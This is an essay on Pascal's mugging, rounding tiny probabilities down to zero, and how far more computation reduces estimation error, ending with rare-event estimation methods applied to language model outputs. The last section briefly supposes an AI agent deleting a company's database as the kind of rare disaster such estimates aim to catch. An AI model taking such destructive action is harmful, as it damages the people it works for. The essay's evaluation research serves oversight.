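# Estimation error in very small probabilities, and whether more computation removes the case for ignoring them

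## Two reasons for ignoring a tiny probability

Decision theory is the study of how a reasoner ought to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Its standard rule is to take the option with the highest expected value, which is calculated by multiplying each possible outcome's value by its probability and adding the products. A lottery ticket that pays $100 with probability 0.5, $200 with probability 0.2 and $300 with probability 0.3 has an expected value of 50 + 40 + 90, or $180. Philosophers and economists usually replace dollars with "utility", a number for how good or how preferable an outcome is, but the calculation is the same.

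Some of the probabilities in such sums are the fixed odds of a lottery. Others are the chooser's own degrees of belief, or credences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) explains. A credence is the probability that a particular reasoner assigns to a claim, such as that an egg is rotten or that a stranger is lying. The standard theory treats credences and lottery odds the same way in the sum.

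The rule gives odd results when one outcome is both extremely unlikely and extremely valuable, because its probability times its value can be larger than everything else in the sum. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* compares two charities. One would certainly save a thousand happy lives. The other would fund research on a mythical substance, with a 10⁻¹⁸ probability of producing 10²⁷ happy lives. The research will almost certainly achieve nothing, but its expected value is a billion lives, a million times that of the first charity.

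### Pascal's mugging

The best-known case of this kind is *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a short comic dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet, promising to return ten times its contents the next day. Pascal declines, putting the chance of such a promise being kept at perhaps 1 in 1,000. The mugger then raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents. Pascal sensibly replies that the bigger the promise, the less he believes it. There might be a 1-in-1,000 chance of seeing 100 livres, but the chance that this person will turn up with 20,000 is much lower.

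So the mugger changes the order of the questions. Claiming magical powers from the Seventh Dimension, enough to deliver any finite amount of good, the mugger asks how likely it is that the powers are real. Pascal says one in a quadrillion. And how likely is it that the powers are real and that the mugger will use them to keep any promise, however extravagant? One in 10 quadrillion, says Pascal, or 10⁻¹⁶. Only then does the mugger name a reward. Pascal has already agreed that 2,000 happy days are twice as good as 1,000, with no falling off, and the two of them count the wallet as worth one happy day. A promise of 10 quadrillion days would make the trade exactly fair. The mugger generously offers 1,000 quadrillion, or 10¹⁸:

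10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 happy days in expectation, against a wallet worth 1.

Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

Nothing in the story is infinite. That separates it from Pascal's Wager, the historical Pascal's argument that an infinite reward in heaven makes belief in God the better bet, and it means that doubts about the arithmetic of infinity do not help him here. What traps him is having agreed to a credence that covers every promise, whatever its size. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, points out that as long as the credence is above zero and there is no ceiling on how good an outcome can be, the mugger can keep raising the offer until accepting it has positive expected utility. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, who named the problem in 2007, used numbers too large to write out in full, and whether a credence can reasonably hold still against promises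 of that size is a separate matter.)

### Rounding down to zero

Most people think Pascal should keep his wallet. One way to reach that answer is to round down to zero, which means treating any probability below some threshold as zero when making a decision. Pascal could still believe there is a 10⁻¹⁶ chance that the mugger is telling the truth, but he would leave that possibility out when calculating expected value.

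The idea goes back to the Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who put a problem to his French colleague Montmort in 1713. A player throws a die until a six appears and receives 1 coin if it comes on the first throw, 2 if on the second, 4 if on the third, and so on. With every extra throw the prize doubles while the chance of getting that far falls only by a sixth, so each term in the expected value is larger than the one before and the sum has no limit. Yet a player who paid an enormous stake for this game would be sure to lose. In a letter of 20 February 1714, Bernoulli concluded that "cases which have a very small probability must be neglected and counted for nulls", even when they carry a very large expected gain. The letter appears in English in the *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013).

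Bernoulli soon had to ask how small is small enough. In 1728 the Genevan mathematician Gabriel Cramer sent him the simpler coin version that later became famous as the St. Petersburg game. The game pays 1 coin if heads comes up on the first toss, 2 if it first comes up on the second, 4 on the third, and so on. Each possible outcome adds half a coin to the expected value, which is therefore infinite, but no sensible person would pay even 20 coins to play. Bernoulli tried to infer a cutoff from that refusal. He reasoned that someone who regards winning 20 coins or more as impossible is treating a probability of 1/32 as zero, and on that basis he valued the game at 2 coins. But he admitted that he could not justify any particular cutoff, since there is no better reason to treat a probability of 1/100 as zero than one of 1/99.

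Later writers were bolder. Kosonen collects several of their thresholds:

| Who proposed it | Threshold | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | chance that a man of 56 dies within a day |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | difference between the daily risk of death at 47 and at 37 |
| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | a personal choice, within reason |

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton revived the proposal to ignore very small probabilities, under the name "Nicolausian discounting". He argues that a decision-maker should discount these probabilities to zero, whatever the utilities attached to them, and maximize expected utility over the remaining outcomes. He objects to the standard rule because, in some situations, people who follow it will very probably, and needlessly, end up poor and close to death.

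Under Monton's threshold of 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, Pascal can ignore the mugger's offer, but only narrowly. His credence that the mugger is both magical and reliable is 10⁻¹⁶, a fifth of the threshold. His credence in the magical powers alone is 10⁻¹⁵, which is above it. If Pascal had been a little less suspicious, the same rule would have kept the offer in his expected-value calculation.

The older thresholds have the opposite problem. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, whose argument the forum essay *Some thoughts on fanaticism* examines, note that driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and that nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a seat belt. Buffon and Condorcet would both have let the driver ignore that risk on a single trip. The essay, which defends rounding down, replies that wearing a seat belt takes almost no effort and that a driver should consider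 the total risk over a lifetime, about 1 in 100. That seems right to me about seat belts, but it implies that the size of a probability depends on how one groups the events.

So a small probability alone is a poor reason to ignore a possibility. In some lotteries every outcome has a small probability, and *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) starts from the intuition that none of those outcomes should be ignored. Anyone who wants to ignore the mugger needs a reason that doesn't apply to every improbable event.

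### Known chances and credences from ignorance

The probability that a fair coin lands heads 53 times in a row is 1 in 2⁵³, or about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. This is almost the same as Pascal's credence in the mugger, and the standard rule treats the two numbers alike. But anyone who accepts that the coin is fair can calculate the first by multiplying 53 halves together, and will get the same answer as everyone else. Pascal came up with the second when questioned in a dark alley. The mugger's only evidence for being an Operator of the Seventh Dimension is a pale face, dark eyes and black clothes, and none of these is a reason to choose 10⁻¹⁶ over 10⁻¹⁴ or 10⁻²⁰. The essay *On expected utility, part 2* makes the same distinction, describing the probability in the mugging as "made-up", in contrast to the odds of a random draw.

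The same difference arises with larger probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin in which a woman may bet on three tennis matches. She knows the players in the first match well and knows they are evenly matched. She has never heard of either player in the second. In the third, she knows that one player is far better, but not which one. Her credence that a given player will win should be one half in each match, yet it seems reasonable for her to bet on the first and avoid the others. If so, the amount of evidence supporting her credence matters to her decision, and a single number does not include it.

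Bernoulli knew every probability in his games exactly, as with the fair coin, and still wanted to treat the smallest as zero. His proposal therefore didn't depend on uncertainty about the probabilities. The case for ignoring the mugger can draw on two further considerations: thinking about remote possibilities takes a lot of time and effort, and very little evidence supports the probability assigned to the mugger's claim.

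### The cost of thinking

There can be too many remote possibilities to consider each one. The probabilities of mutually exclusive possibilities cannot add up to more than 1, so as many as 10 quadrillion of them could have a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ each. A person who spent one second on each would need more than 300 million years. When time is limited, it is better to consider the likely outcomes and ignore the rest.

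This argument applies to the mugging too. The mugger supplies one hypothesis and does the multiplication, which Pascal can check in a minute, but many other hypotheses are about as improbable and have stakes about as high. Perhaps some other being will reward Pascal for keeping his wallet, or punish him for encouraging muggers. Pascal would need to examine these rivals too, which takes much more computation, because otherwise the mugger decides which hypotheses he considers.

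An exchange on an internet forum illustrates the limits of this reason. One participant recommended rejecting components with extremely low probabilities, however large their utilities, to "ignore noise". This worked at least for humans, the participant added, though an artificial general intelligence might have to do something else. Another participant agreed that it was a good heuristic for anyone with bounded computing resources, but said that a decision theory should also be able to handle the extreme case of an agent with enough computing power to take those components into account.

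I think the objection succeeds when the reason for ignoring tiny probabilities is the computation needed to evaluate them. A machine that checked a billion possibilities a second would finish a list of 10 quadrillion in under four months, although this figure is only an illustration because real possibilities may take much longer to evaluate. An agent with unlimited computation would have no excuse for not working out the answer. Limited computation does excuse a reasoner from doing so, but it gives no grounds for thinking that the answer would be zero.

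### A number with little behind it

Later in the same exchange the participant who had wanted to ignore noise moved to different ground, and said that the issue was how accurately anyone can evaluate such probabilities. This worry does not obviously depend on the price of computing. The gap between an estimated probability and the probability that the estimator was trying to capture is called estimation error, and in Pascal's case even a modest error, by the standards of such numbers, changes what he should do:

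| Probability that the mugger delivers | Expected happy days from a promise of 10¹⁸ | Worth a wallet valued at 1? |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁴ | 10,000 | yes |
| 10⁻¹⁶ (Pascal's figure) | 100 | yes |
| 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 | break-even |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 0.01 | no |

Pascal's figure is poorly grounded, but that does not by itself show whether it is too high or too low. If it is more than a hundred times too high, he has made a bad trade, but if it is a hundred times too low, the trade is far better than he supposed.

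Unlimited computation might remove some of this error. Pascal has a lifetime of experience with strangers, promises and the laws of nature, and has presumably not worked out everything it implies about visitors from the Seventh Dimension. A better calculation from the same evidence could change his estimate a lot. In other cases, more calculation would not help because the evidence is missing. The woman who has never heard of either tennis player cannot work out who will win by thinking harder about their names. How far unlimited computation would answer the objection to Pascal's number depends on whether his error comes mostly from unfinished calculation or from missing evidence.

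Suppose some of the estimation error remains after more computation. It might justify ignoring the probability or only adjusting it, and Pascal would behave differently in each case. If he cuts his credence a thousandfold, to 10⁻¹⁹, the offer is worth a tenth of a happy day and he keeps his wallet, but he should hand it over once the promise rises above 10¹⁹ days. If he rounds the probability down to zero, he will refuse however many days the stranger promises, even if the stranger could keep the promise.

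## Finding out what kind of error an estimate contains

Pascal's 10⁻¹⁶ may not be the kind of number that can be wrong. Pascal gave it when the mugger asked how likely he thought it was that the mugger would keep his promise. If a credence is only a degree of confidence, an honest report of one seems no more open to correction than an honest report of a headache. The number would then contain no estimation error, and more computation could not make it more accurate.

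But people who ask for a probability, such as a patient asking how likely a tumour is to return, usually want to know more than how confident someone feels. The philosopher Nevin Climenhaga argues that the probabilities in this sort of reasoning are degrees of support, which are relations between claims that hold independently of anyone's mind and determine how confident it is rational to be. Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, uses the term evidential probability for the degree to which a body of evidence supports a claim. It varies with the evidence, so it can differ between Pascal and the mugger, who knows whether he is lying. Pascal's credence can be too high or too low because the evidential probability doesn't depend on how confident he feels.

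Timothy Williamson's *E = K, but what about R?* gives the example of Holocaust deniers, who can be perfectly consistent. If they are blinkered enough, their denial may fit everything they take for granted, but it is still improbable on the evidence they have.

Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, continues Bostrom's story with a friend, Arnauld, who points out two errors Pascal could make. He may misjudge how the mugger looks in a dark alley. Even if he sees the mugger clearly, he may misjudge how likely someone who looks like that is to be honest. Either error could turn a good trade into a bad one.

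A credence can also differ from the evidential probability without anyone being careless. Lennertz fills in an example from the philosopher Jason Konek, in which Amy knows that her package has arrived if and only if the prime number 2⁸²⁵⁸⁹⁹³³ − 1 ends in 1 or 3. She also knows that a prime this large must end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. She hasn't worked out which, so she is 50% confident that the package has arrived, which seems reasonable. But her evidence already settles the question, so the evidential probability is either 0 or 1, and her credence is off by a half either way. She could find the answer with a short calculation. The last digits of the powers of 2 repeat in the cycle 2, 4, 8, 6, and 82,589,933 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, so the power ends in 2, the prime ends in 1, and the package has arrived.

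### What a strict subjectivist would still deny

A strict subjectivist requires only that credences obey the rules of probability and change in the right way when evidence comes in. Most people who learned only that 80% of Scandinavians are Swedes would be 80% confident that a Scandinavian called Peterson is a Swede. The subjectivist also allows 10%, as long as that fits the person's earlier credences. The subjectivist likewise denies that a pale face and dark eyes support any particular probability of magical powers. A person whose prior led consistently to a probability of 1 in 100 would lose the wallet without having made a mistake.

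This view still allows for some errors. Pascal's prior and observations together imply a probability, but he may come up with a different one in the alley. Amy's 50% also breaks the rules of probability, which assign every mathematical truth a probability of 1. So even on the strictest view, a credence can contain computing error, the part of the error that more calculation on the same evidence would remove. But the subjectivist rejects any complaint about the prior itself.

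The objective view also has problems. Lennertz asks how probable it is, given our evidence, that it rained in Rome on 1 January of the year 0, and is only "moderately optimistic" that such questions have true answers. So little evidence bears on the mugger's claim that it may support only a range of probabilities, not a single number. But a credence can still fall outside that range. If Pascal thought the mugger was 30% likely to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension, that credence would surely be mistaken.

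### Sorting errors by what would reduce them

Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect, later called Laplace's demon, that could foresee the entire future. Bradley (2011), in *Scientific Uncertainty*, distinguishes three things the demon would need: the right equations, perfect data about the present, and infinite computing power. Human forecasters fall short in all three, and correcting one shortfall does little to correct the others. Unlike the demon, they can also overlook a possibility altogether.

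*A Nonparametric Bayesian Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in Stochastic Simulation* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2019) mentions the simulation of a health service in which patients arrive at random times. Such a simulation can contain three kinds of error. A short run gives a noisy answer, and more computation removes the noise. If the hospital has kept few records of real arrivals, the simulated arrival rate will be somewhat wrong however long the program runs. If the analysts have assumed a distribution of the wrong shape, such as one with a single peak when the real arrivals have two, even unlimited records won't correct the error.

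Whether a lack of data counts as an error depends on what the estimate is meant to match. The woman who has never heard of either tennis player is 50% confident in each. Her evidence supports exactly that, so she has not misjudged the evidential probability, but she may be far from the odds a well-informed fan would give. Similarly, an estimate of how often a certain kind of dam fails can be far from the true rate when records are scarce, even if it is the best estimate the records allow.

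*Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (Kennedy and O’Hagan, 2001) lists six sources of uncertainty in a computer model's predictions. The last column below adds what would reduce each one.

| Source | What it means | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter uncertainty | The right values for some of the model's inputs are unknown | Data |
| Model inadequacy | Even with the right inputs, the output differs from the true average | A better model |
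| Residual variability | The real process varies under the same stated conditions | A model with more conditions, or nothing if the process is truly random |
| Parametric variability | The user leaves some conditions open, and the output varies with them | Specifying those conditions |
| Observation error | The measurements behind the model are inaccurate | Better measurements |
| Code uncertainty | The program's output for a given input is unknown until someone runs it | Calculation |

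Some of these aren't errors in a probability. Residual variability is often what the probability describes. For example, a coin known to be fair still lands unpredictably, and one half is still the correct probability of heads.

Code uncertainty matters most when a program is slow, because researchers then run it for only a few inputs and fit a fast approximation to the results. Volodina and Challenor (2021), in *The importance of uncertainty quantification in model reproducibility*, demonstrate this on a simple formula. They calculate its value at six points and fit a curve with a margin of error. The margin is zero at the six points and widens away from them, although the formula has a definite value everywhere. More calculation can remove this uncertainty without new observations. *A Comprehensive Survey of Inverse Uncertainty Quantification of Physical Model Parameters* (2021) notes that,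 for programs that simulate nuclear reactors, code uncertainty becomes zero when the original program replaces the approximation.

Running a program on more inputs does not reduce error from model inadequacy. Even running it on every possible input would establish only what its equations imply, and those equations may be wrong.

### The unlimited-computation test

To classify a suspected error in a probability, we can ask whether a reasoner with the same evidence and unlimited computation would still make it. If not, it is computing error; otherwise, it belongs to the remaining error.

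It might seem that nothing could survive the test when the target is an evidential probability, which depends only on the evidence. But a calculation has to start from a prior and a list of hypotheses, and a flawless calculation from a badly chosen prior gives a bad answer. (The strict subjectivist, of course, would not accept that a consistent prior can be badly chosen.)

An error's usual label doesn't always match the result of the test. Volodina and Challenor classify the missing detail of clouds in climate simulations as a fault of the model. These simulations typically divide the globe into cells 100 to 300 kilometres across, which are too coarse to calculate clouds directly, so modellers use an approximation. Faster computers would allow smaller cells, so this is computing error to the extent that scientists already know the physics of clouds. The survey of reactor programs groups numerical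 approximation with model uncertainty because the two are hard to tell apart in practice.

An apparent shortage of data can also be a shortage of computation. In Bradley's example, a thermometer reads 13.45°C when the temperature is nearer 13.452934°C. If the instrument can't measure more precisely, the missing digits are a lack of evidence. But forecasters may also round off figures they do have, because longer ones slow the calculation and a forecast is useless if it arrives after the day it covers. With unlimited computation, they would not need to round.

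Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, suggests that people who ask themselves what odds they would accept usually consult only one of several mental models. Their overall probability would have to combine corrected versions of all these models, which may be much harder to compute. If that is right, the 10⁻¹⁶ that Pascal produced on the spot is probably one model's answer, and some of its error is computing error. Karnofsky compares each model's estimate with what the model would give if its owner were "more intelligent and informed". The test separates those two improvements, since computation alone might provide more intelligence but could not provide more information.

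#### Errors from a missing idea

Missing ideas are harder to classify. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that much of modern cryptography relies on. The curves came from "seed" numbers that the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied without explanation, and some people suspected a hidden backdoor. The best explanation anyone had was that an NSA employee had made the seeds by scrambling a joke sentence, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". The seeds actually came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock, as researchers at the AI company Anthropic discovered using its model Claude (*Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, 2026). Valsorda rebuilt the procedure to check it and concludes in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) that it reinforces confidence in the curves.

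The seeds had been public for 26 years, and the generator is part of a common software standard, but people hadn't thought to try it. An unlimited search through the known generators and every plausible starting time would have found the answer anyway, so anyone who overestimated the chance of a backdoor because they lacked this explanation was making a computing error. It was a computing error only because the true explanation lay in a space that a program could search. Searching for longer doesn't help if the reasoner's hypotheses don't include the truth. The procedure also yields about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda has found no good explanation for the missing half. A longer search might find one, or it might lie outside the hypotheses being searched.

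#### When computation leads to new evidence

The test holds the evidence fixed, but in practice computation can help a reasoner get new evidence. An agent with plenty of computation could work out which observation would be most informative, or design the instrument needed to make that observation. Pascal, for example, might think of a question that only a genuine Operator of the Seventh Dimension could answer. The answer would be new evidence, so the error it removed would count as remaining error, even though Pascal had used computation to come up with the question.

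Remaining error is therefore not always permanent, and an agent with unlimited computation may be better placed to reduce it than one without. How much better depends on how quickly results arrive. Xie and colleagues mention that a biopharmaceutical takes 9 to 12 months to make and another 2 to 3 to test, and a faster computer does little to shorten that wait. The mugger wants an answer tonight, so the agent would have to decide long before results like these came in.

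### Adding the errors together

Suppose engineers use a simulation to estimate that a dam has a 10⁻⁸ chance of failing in any year. Orders of magnitude are a natural scale for errors in a number this small, so an error of 1 means being wrong by a factor of 10, and an error of 2 by a factor of 100. Russell does much the same for Pascal, using the logarithm of the odds. Suppose also that the error has three sources, and that the typical size (standard deviation) of the error from each is 1 for running too few simulations, 0.5 for short records of the river's flow, and 2 for uncertainty about whether the model describes extreme floods correctly. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any others.

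If the errors are independent, their sizes don't simply add, because an overestimate from one source will sometimes cancel an underestimate from another. Their squares, the variances, do add:

√(1² + 0.5² + 2²) = √5.25 ≈ 2.29

The engineers then buy a hundred times as much computation. With ordinary random sampling this cuts the computing error to a tenth of its size:

√(0.1² + 0.5² + 2²) = √4.26 ≈ 2.06

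They have almost eliminated one of their three errors and the total has fallen by only a tenth. If the errors follow a bell curve, the estimate used to have a 95% chance of being within about 4.5 orders of magnitude of the truth, and now the same chance applies to a range of about 4. The result would have been very different if the model had been the smaller problem:

| Case | Computing | Data | Model | Total | As a factor |
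|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor model | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.29 | 195 |
| Poor model, 100 times the computation | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.06 | 116 |
| Poor model, unlimited computation | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.06 | 115 |
| Better model, too few runs | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.29 | 195 |
| Better model, 100 times the computation | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.14 | 14 |

The two starting estimates are equally unreliable, but a hundredfold increase in computation makes one about fourteen times more precise and barely improves the other. The engineers cannot tell from the total of 2.29 which one they have.

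Because the errors are squared, the largest one dominates the total. In the poor-model case, the model contributes 4 of the 5.25 units of variance, or about 76%. Computing contributes 19%, so even infinite computation could remove only that share.

For some methods, a split like this is exact. *Posterior and Computational Uncertainty in Gaussian Processes* (Wenger, Pleiss and colleagues, 2022) studies a technique for fitting curves to data and estimating how uncertain the fit is. The exact calculation is too slow for large datasets, and the usual approximations leave out the uncertainty they introduce. Wenger and colleagues prove that, for the methods they develop, the total uncertainty divides into one part from the finite data and another from the finite computation. Neither part covers the possibility that the model has the wrong form, which is the largest source of error in the dam example.

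The dam calculation also assumes that the errors are independent. If the computing and model errors tended to go in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.5, the total would start at 2.69 and the extra computation would reduce it to 2.11, a larger reduction than with independent errors.

A bigger complication is that the engineers could use their new computation to run a more flexible model that was previously too slow. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) divides a neural network's error into three parts, which come from the limits of what the chosen family of networks can represent, the finite sample of data, and incomplete optimization during training. A larger family typically reduces the first part, but, as *Computational Complexity of Sub-Linear Convergent Algorithms* (2022) explains, it takes longer to train and increases the second. Similarly, a more flexible flood model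 might reduce the 2, but with the same short river records it would probably increase the 0.5.

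## Measuring how much more computation would help

The dam engineers could have predicted what a hundredfold increase in computation would do to their computing error, because simple simulation follows a formula. Suppose a program simulates a year at the dam N times, the dam fails in each run with probability p, and the program reports the fraction of runs that ended in failure. The number of failures will average Np, and when p is small its standard deviation is about √(Np). Dividing the standard deviation by the average gives the relative error of the estimate:

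√(Np) ÷ Np = 1/√(Np)

The relative error depends only on the expected number of failures. An error of 10% requires 100 expected failures, which means about 10¹¹ runs if the probability of failure is 10⁻⁹. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives the same number of runs. A looser standard, a 95% chance of being within a factor of ten of the truth, requires only three expected failures, because the chance of seeing none is then 5%.

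| Probability | Runs for a 95% chance of being within a factor of 10 | Runs for a 10% error | Time for a 10% error at a million runs a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 10 million | 10 seconds |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 10¹¹ | 28 hours |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁸ | 32,000 years |

The probability in the last row is the size of Pascal's credence in the mugger, but nobody knows how to write a simulation in which real Operators of the Seventh Dimension appear at the right rate. Simulated runs also can't show whether the simulation resembles the world, because testing that requires real-world trials.

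Running too few simulations can make every estimate of a small probability badly wrong, even though the estimates are correct on average. If p is 10⁻⁹ and the program stops after a million runs, it will report zero about 999 times out of 1,000. The other time, a single failure will occur and the program will report one in a million, which is a thousand times too high. Someone who is short of computation will therefore tend to round small probabilities down to zero without having decided to ignore them.

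### Importance sampling

The number of simulation runs needed to see an event of probability p even once grows in proportion to 1/p (*Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork*, 2026). Importance sampling avoids this by simulating an altered system in which the event is common, then correcting the estimate for the alteration.

The chance that a fair coin lands heads 30 times in a row makes a good test, because the answer is known to be 1 in 2³⁰, or 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Simple simulation would need about 10¹¹ sets of 30 tosses to get within 10%. Importance sampling goes as follows:

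1. Replace the fair coin with one that lands heads 90% of the time. About 4.2% of sets are now all heads.
2. Each time this happens, add to the total a weight instead of 1. The weight is the probability of that set with the fair coin divided by its probability with the biased coin, or (0.5/0.9)³⁰, which is about 2.2 × 10⁻⁸.
3. Divide the total by the number of sets, including those that scored nothing. The result will be close to 0.042 × 2.2 × 10⁻⁸, or 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

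Yang and colleagues split the variance of such an estimate into two parts. In relative terms, the squared error is

(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

where r is the share of runs in which the altered system produces the event, and D measures how far the alteration distorts the relative frequencies of the different ways in which the event can happen. Thirty heads can happen in only one way, so D is zero. With r at 4.2%, an error of 10% takes about 2,300 sets of tosses, a saving of more than 40 million times.

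If the event is instead 30 tosses that all land the same way, heads or tails, its probability doubles, but the biased coin will produce 30 tails only about once in 10³⁰ sets. In practice the estimate will settle at 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, half the right answer, and nothing in the results will look wrong. The observed weights will all be equal, which suggests that D is zero, when it is actually about 10²⁸. The method is still correct on average, because a set of 30 tails would carry a weight of nearly 10²¹, but such a set will almost certainly never be observed. If the event could happen in 99 other ways, all as probable as the first but almost never produced by the altered system, the estimate would be a hundred times too low and would look just as precise.

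More of the same computation won't remove this computing error in any realistic time. Using a tails-biased coin for half of the runs will, but a person or a search program has to think of trying tails first. Yang and colleagues warn that researchers can't confirm from the weights they observe that the altered system covers the paths nobody has seen.

### Splitting

Another method, called splitting, keeps the original system and breaks the rare event into a chain of more common ones. A flood has to pass every lower mark on the dam before it can reach the top. Suppose the water has a one-in-ten chance of reaching the first mark, a one-in-ten chance of rising from there to the second, and so on for nine marks, the last of them at the top. The probability of a flood that reaches the top is then 10⁻⁹, and a program can estimate it in stages:

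1. Run the simulation 8,100 times and record the fraction of runs that reach the first mark, which will be about a tenth.
2. Discard the runs that fell short, and copy the survivors until there are 8,100 again.
3. Continue each copy from where it stands, with fresh random numbers for the weather still to come, and record the fraction that reach the next mark.
4. Repeat until the water reaches the top, then multiply the nine fractions together.

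Each of the nine fractions has a relative error of about 3.3%. The squares of these errors add up to the square of the total error, which is therefore 10%. Reaching that accuracy takes 72,900 partial runs instead of 10¹¹ complete ones.

That figure assumes the copies quickly become independent of one another. If they don't, the 8,100 survivors at a late stage may all descend from one or two early runs, and they contain much less information than 8,100 independent runs would. The marks can also be poorly chosen. If a dam can fail at an ordinary water level because its foundations have eroded, a program that ranks runs by water height will discard most of those failures at the first mark. The final estimate will be too low, and as with the biased coin, the error can't be detected from the runs that remain.

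### Rare outputs of a known neural network

Computing error is easier to isolate with a trained neural network than with a dam, where it is hard to distinguish from a fault in the model of the river. Researchers can know all of the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, and can specify exactly how to draw inputs at random. Together these determine the probability of a given output, so any error in the researchers' estimate is computing error.

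Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set up the first test of this kind for language models. Wu and Hilton, who worked at the Alignment Research Center, were concerned that a model might do something disastrous too rarely to show up in testing. They fed three small models random strings of tokens (words or fragments of words) and asked how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next token. The true probabilities lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could run the model 65,536 times, too few for most of these events to appear even once in simple simulation. To get reference values for comparison, Wu and Hilton ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of input.

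Two importance-sampling methods searched for inputs that would produce the token, and two other methods extrapolated from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. The better extrapolation method split the internal state from each run into two parts and paired every first part with every second part, so that n runs gave n² artificial states. This is valid only if the two parts vary independently. Importance sampling performed best, and the better extrapolation method also outperformed simple simulation.

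For the rarest tokens, however, the importance-sampling searches often found no suitable input and returned zero. Wu and Hilton handled the zeros by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that anyone using these methods in practice would not have the true probabilities to fit. They repeated the test without the adjustment and added a form of splitting that works on the model's internal state. Splitting returned fewer zeros than the searches and was less biased than extrapolation, which tended to guess too high, but its individual estimates were more scattered. Splitting usually did better when the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, while extrapolation did better when underestimates were penalized much more, because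 of its upward bias.

The splitting method needs a formula for how the internal states are distributed, and Parulekar and Liu fitted one to samples. They traced the method's worst underestimates mainly to a poor fit in the extremes of that distribution, rather than to copies that had failed to spread out. Even perfect splitting could therefore have given the wrong answer. The comparison figures are also inexact, because at a probability of 10⁻⁹, 4.3 billion runs produce about four hits, which leaves a relative error of 48%.

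#### How far the methods had come by late 2026

In 2025 Erik Jones and colleagues published a forecasting method. Parulekar and Liu describe it as using the statistics of extremes to predict, from a small set of tests, how the risk of a rare behaviour grows as a model is used more widely. The method does not measure single events.

Yang and colleagues achieved the largest savings on single events. They used importance sampling, with a retrained copy of the model as the altered system. They trained the copy to produce the event often, with a penalty for straying too far from the original, then corrected each run by the ratio of the two models' probabilities, as with the biased coin. In most of their tests, the event was that one or more chosen tokens appeared anywhere in a passage the model wrote. The table gives the number of runs needed for a 95% chance that the estimate is within a factor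 of ten of the true probability, using GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million weights.

| Event | Probability | Simple runs | Runs of the altered model | Saving in runs | Saving including retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the", "was", "and", in that order, within 10 tokens | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | 12 times | none (about 60 times slower) |
| "the", "was", "connect", in that order, within 10 tokens | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 2,090 times | 35 times |
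| "the", "was", "connect", in any order, within 10 tokens | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 196 times | 11 times |
| One given token within 50 tokens (average of ten events) | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 84,000 times | 949 times |

Retraining takes 38,400 runs for each single-token event, so it is wasteful for common events but well worth doing for rare ones. The three tokens in any order are harder than the same tokens in a fixed order, because the altered model has to cover all six possible orders. As in the heads-and-tails problem, the model can miss some of the ways the event can happen, and here there are more of them.

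Yang and colleagues knew the right answers because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each step, including those it doesn't choose. Averaging a given token's probabilities over ordinary runs, counting only its first appearance in each, gives an accurate figure even if the model never writes it. For the rarest tokens in 50-token passages, the error was under 1%. No such shortcut exists for the events that worry people most, such as an AI agent deleting a company's database, so it is hard to know whether the savings in computation would carry over to them. With a larger model, Gemma-2, the savings were still substantial but generally smaller.

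#### Estimates without any runs

The shortcut uses knowledge of how the network operates in place of counts. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) take this much further in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, where they run no inputs through the network. (The first author is Wilson Wu; Hilton's co-author in 2024 was Gabriel Wu.) Their method starts with a description of the random inputs that covers their averages, how they vary together, and some finer details of the distribution's shape. It then calculates how each layer changes that description, through to the output.

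This method estimated probabilities near 2 in a million with an error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary runs. With the same amount of computation, simple simulation would have reported zero 99% of the time. The result holds for networks with random weights but not for trained ones, whose weights contain structure that the method doesn't track.

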